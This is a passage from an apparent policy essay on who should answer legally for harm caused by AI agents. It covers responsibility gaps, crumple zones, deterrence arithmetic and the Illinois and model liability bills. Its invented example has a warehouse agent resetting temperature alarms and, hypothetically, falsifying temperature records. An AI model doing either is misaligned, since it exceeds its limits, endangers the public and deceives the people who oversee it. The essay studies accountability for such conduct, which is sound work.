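Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, cites both cases in support of a new offence that would apply only to companies. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence. He rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express. As drafted, the offence would not cover the food distributor, which used an agent that someone else had built.

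### What people can know and control

The case for keeping personal accountability narrow is that people should answer only for what they could know about and control. Its best-known version is *The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias. Normally, a machine's operator is responsible if it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Matthias argued that this division of responsibility fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.

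One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's operator did not choose this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias concluded that nobody can justly be held responsible for such an outcome. In his view, society must either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

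The argument does little to excuse the head of operations, who had a warning and could have acted on it. It is a better defence for the chief executive, who did not know that the agent was resetting alarms. But Matthias also argued that systems that learn by trial and error will inevitably make errors. An executive who accepts this knows that the agent will do something wrong, even if he cannot tell what. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treated this as a separate question, but it is the main question for a chief executive who approves an agent.

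Santoni de Sio and a co-author (2021) later argued that there are several responsibility gaps rather than one. For example, someone may owe the public an explanation for what a machine did without deserving blame for it.

The law may also punish the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

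One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

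Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

At the distributor, the warehouse manager is the obvious candidate for a crumple zone, because she was in charge of the building and the spoiled chicken left it under her supervision. If the company had never given her the authority to override the agent, punishing her would be unfair and would teach the company nothing. *United States v. Park* gives her some protection, because she could argue that she was powerless to prevent the shipment.

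However, Elish's argument does not support exempting the chief executive from personal accountability. He was far from the warehouse, but he had more control than the manager over what the agent could do. The argument applies better to an AI officer who has no power to stop a launch, since a company could pay such an officer well to take the blame as its "crumple zone".

### Answering for the choice to delegate

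Those who would go further point out that the chief executive fully understood his decision to let software run the cooling without anyone approving each step. Courts have begun to reason similarly about organisations. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled on a government project that had used ChatGPT to sort grants. According to the law firm Sidley, the judge held that the government could not escape liability "by scapegoating ChatGPT", because ChatGPT was its "chosen instrument".

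Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, gives this view a philosophical basis. He uses the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver could not have foreseen the accident, but it would be appalling for him to tell the parents that it had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation of what he did and an assurance that he took care. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault and did not foresee the particular accident.

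Applied to AI, this produces what Kiener calls an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The chief executive, the head of operations and the engineers who built the agent all contributed to the spoiled food, and all had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Each owes the sixty patients an explanation. But if dozens of people owe one, each may wait for somebody else to give it. A rule that names a senior manager for each part of the business helps because it settles who has to speak first.

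For Kiener, answering for harm means explaining it and perhaps apologising, and a person who took proper care can then avoid blame. His argument therefore supports calling a chief executive to a public hearing about harm he could not have foreseen, but not fining or imprisoning him. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, adds that if preventing the harm was impracticable, making the human pay deters nobody and may be unfair.

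Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, thinks true gaps in accountability are possible but probably rare, because harm can usually be traced to a failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision. The exceptions are harm that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care, and offences that require knowledge or intent that no person had. In these cases, he would attribute the failure to the company. Some American courts already combine what several employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. At the distributor, this could mean combining the manager's discovery of warm chicken with an engineer's knowledge that the agent could reset alarms, even if the two never spoke. Petrin hopes that personal liability will shrink as AI takes over more decisions, and that managers will answer mainly for whether they set up proper systems and controls.

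The main objection to a company-centred approach is that executives can deliberately stay ignorant. A chief executive who suspects that the agent is cutting corners can ask for monthly totals instead of incident reports. As in the Boeing case, the vaguer reports may protect him. Dotterweich's conviction rested partly on this concern. The U.S. Supreme Court preferred to place the hardship on people who at least had "the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on a helpless public.

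Removing ignorance as a defence altogether would add to the useless paperwork and excessive caution that critics fear from the British regime. A better test is what an executive would have learned by asking the questions a careful person in her job would ask. The chief executive could not have guessed how the agent would save electricity, but he could have asked who would be told if food got warm. Executives who arranged to stay ignorant would fail this test, while those who were only unlucky would pass, which is close to the British standard of reasonable steps.

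### When the board's own software loses the warning

Suppose instead that the warehouse manager's email had reached the board, in an appendix to 700 pages of papers. The directors read a five-page summary written by an AI system, which left the email out. Under the Boeing ruling, a warning counts only if directors actually saw it, so the summary might protect them.

Maria Lucia Passador and Maria Lillà Montagnani, two professors at Bocconi University in Milan, want the law in Europe to prevent this. Board Agenda reported in January 2026 that they would keep the business judgment rule only for directors who can show "informed stewardship". Directors would not need to become programmers, but they would have to know what to ask about an AI system's output and question it. They would also have to insist on being able to trace where the output came from, and record why they relied on it.

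Australia's Federal Court took a similar view when it commented on directors' use of AI in a 2026 case about the directors and managers of the casino company Star Entertainment. As Petrin describes the judgment, directors may use AI to find their way through board papers but should be wary of letting a summary replace careful reading. They cannot excuse themselves by saying there was too much to read. The court also wanted boards to adopt formal policies on AI rather than quietly tolerate its use.

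These proposals concern a much narrower form of delegation than letting an agent run a warehouse. A director who asks for a summary chooses the tool, sees its output and can easily check it against the papers, for example by searching them for the word "temperature". Lack of control is therefore a weak argument against personal accountability here. The danger is that documentation becomes a ritual, and a board adopts the same paragraph about its "critical engagement" with AI at every meeting. Petrin also warns that directors may eventually breach their duty of care by *not* using AI, if it becomes common and clearly improves their decisions.

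### What would deter a chief executive

Fairness is only half of the question. Personal penalties are also supposed to change what executives do, and arithmetic shows how hard that is when disasters are rare. Suppose the distributor's chief executive will earn a $10 million bonus if the agent cuts costs, and there is a 2% chance that it causes a disaster. To cancel out the bonus, the penalty would have to satisfy:

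2% × penalty = $10 million

penalty = $10 million ÷ 0.02 = $500 million

This calculation assumes that he cares only about money, judges the risk correctly and always pays after a disaster. If only half of disasters lead to a penalty, the penalty has to be $1 billion. If he optimistically puts the risk at 0.2%, a $500 million penalty deters him as much as a certain loss of $1 million. Shame and the fear of prison make him more careful than the calculation implies, but insurance and reimbursement by the company make him less careful.

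Very few executives could pay $500 million. An executive who owns $40 million can lose at most $40 million in court, and a 2% chance of that costs him $800,000 on average. He would still come out more than $9 million ahead.

A penalty large enough to stop him might also be a mistake. The expected harm to outsiders is 2% of $200 million, or $4 million, so using the agent may be worthwhile if it saves $30 million in electricity. A distributor that had to pay for all the harm would weigh these figures itself. It would also have a reason to spend $1 million on separate alarms if they cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%, because that would save $3 million in expected damages. This is the economic argument for making the company pay and not penalizing its executives.

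Personal accountability fails when the harm is greater than the company can pay for. If an AI agent has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But a company worth $2 billion can lose no more than $2 billion, which makes its own expected loss at most $40 million. So neither the company nor its chief executive has enough at stake.

The alternative is to penalise people for breaking duties they owe before any harm occurs. An inspector is much more likely to find a missing alarm than an agent is to cause a disaster, so the penalty can be much smaller.

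| What triggers the penalty | Chance that it happens | Penalty that cancels a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster | 2% | $500 million |
| A disaster, if only half lead to a penalty | 1% | $1 billion |
| An inspector finds that he skipped a required safeguard | 50% | $20 million |
| The same, with better inspections | 80% | $12.5 million |

The same logic applies to clawback, which means taking back pay an executive has already earned. If the chief executive loses his bonus only after a disaster, it is still worth $9.8 million to him on average, compared with about $5 million at most if he also loses it when an inspector finds a missing safeguard. American stock exchanges already require listed companies to recover bonuses that were based on misstated accounts, even from executives who did nothing wrong. A board could write a similar rule for safety into its executives' contracts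 without waiting for a law.

A ban from office can be a stronger deterrent than a financial penalty, because neither an insurer nor the company can serve it for the executive. If he expects to earn $3 million a year for another ten years, a permanent ban costs him $30 million. If he has a 50% chance of being caught, his expected loss is $15 million, which is more than the bonus. A ban also keeps a reckless person from being in charge of another AI agent. But it would hardly worry an executive who planned to retire next year, and a permanent ban for one missing alarm would be grossly disproportionate. Bans suit people who knowingly skip an important safeguard or do so repeatedly.

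Ramakrishnan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about frontier developers. He argues that liability after harm occurs is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, since society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate and reduce those risks beforehand. Deciding what to require is difficult because experts do not yet agree on what makes an agent safe. Until they do, it is fairer to punish executives for failing to run tests, pass on warnings or tell the truth about the results than for choosing a safeguard that turns out not to work.

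### A shield and a strict rule

Two proposals from 2026 differ on when developers should pay for catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have shielded a developer from liability if it had published a safety protocol and a report on its tests. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model text for state lawmakers, would make developers pay however careful they had been.

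| Subject | SB 3444 | Strict-liability model bill |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer pays | If it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or did not meet the bill's conditions | Whenever its frontier model causes catastrophic harm |
| Harm covered | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, through certain weapons or through conduct by the model that would be a crime for a human | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
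| Does it matter that the model acted on its own? | Yes; such conduct is one of the routes to the shield | No; the developer cannot use this as a defence |
| Board members | Not mentioned | Exempt unless they manage the development, testing or release of models day to day |
| Status | Never left committee | Proposed text only |

At $200 million and sixty patients, the harm in the invented incident is too small for the shield and almost certainly too small for strict liability, so ordinary law would decide who pays. Other proposals would cover it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a summary of a federal bill, describes how victims and attorneys general could sue developers under product liability law for defective design or failure to warn. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) introduces a model bill for the states with a similar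 aim.

Now suppose that agents built on one developer's model falsify temperature records in the same way at twenty distributors within a year, causing $4 billion of damage. Under the strict-liability bill, the developer owes all of it and the distributors owe nothing, though victims could still sue the distributors for negligence. Under SB 3444, the developer could argue that the shield applies because falsifying records would be a crime if a human did it. If the developer had published its protocol and followed it until the model's release, it would owe nothing unless it had been reckless.

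Under SB 3444, a warning from the warehouse managers might prove recklessness if it reached the developer and executives there ignored it, so the developer would have a reason not to collect such warnings. Under the strict rule, the developer pays whether or not it knew, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability on the grounds that victims cannot prove negligence without access to evidence held by the developer. It compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. Petrin doubts that strict liability suits AI in general because the risks vary so much between uses, but he accepts that it may suit narrow applications. The model bill partly meets his objection by covering only the most capable models and the worst harms. Slabe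 warns that a rule that treats a careful developer like a negligent one may deter useful work, but he is writing about criminal law and is sympathetic to strict liability for damages.

The argument for a liability shield is that a developer facing unlimited claims might withhold a useful model or say as little as possible about its risks. SB 3444 would have rewarded openness but required little of developers in return. A developer with its own protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, which several of the largest developers had already done by signing the code of practice. Victims of a disaster would have lost their claims in exchange for documents that the companies were already publishing.

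Both texts would affect executives, though neither is mainly about them. If SB 3444 spared the developer a $4 billion judgment, its shareholders would have much less to recover from the directors. Under strict liability, the company would lose the full amount, and its shareholders would have a strong reason to look for evidence of bad faith.

The model bill may also go further than intended. It defines a developer to include any "person" that controls a developer through day-to-day authority over training, testing or release. This was probably meant for parent companies. But the bill exempts only board members who lack such authority, which suggests that individuals who have it could count as developers. On that reading, a head of research who had done everything right could personally owe $4 billion. Lawmakers in any state that adopts the text should make clear whether they intend this.

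Illinois chose neither approach. The Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May. On 6 July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that only the attorney general can enforce it. The developer faces the penalties for a missed audit or a false statement. The act therefore imposes duties before any harm occurs, but it does not put the bonus or career of an executive who neglects them at risk.
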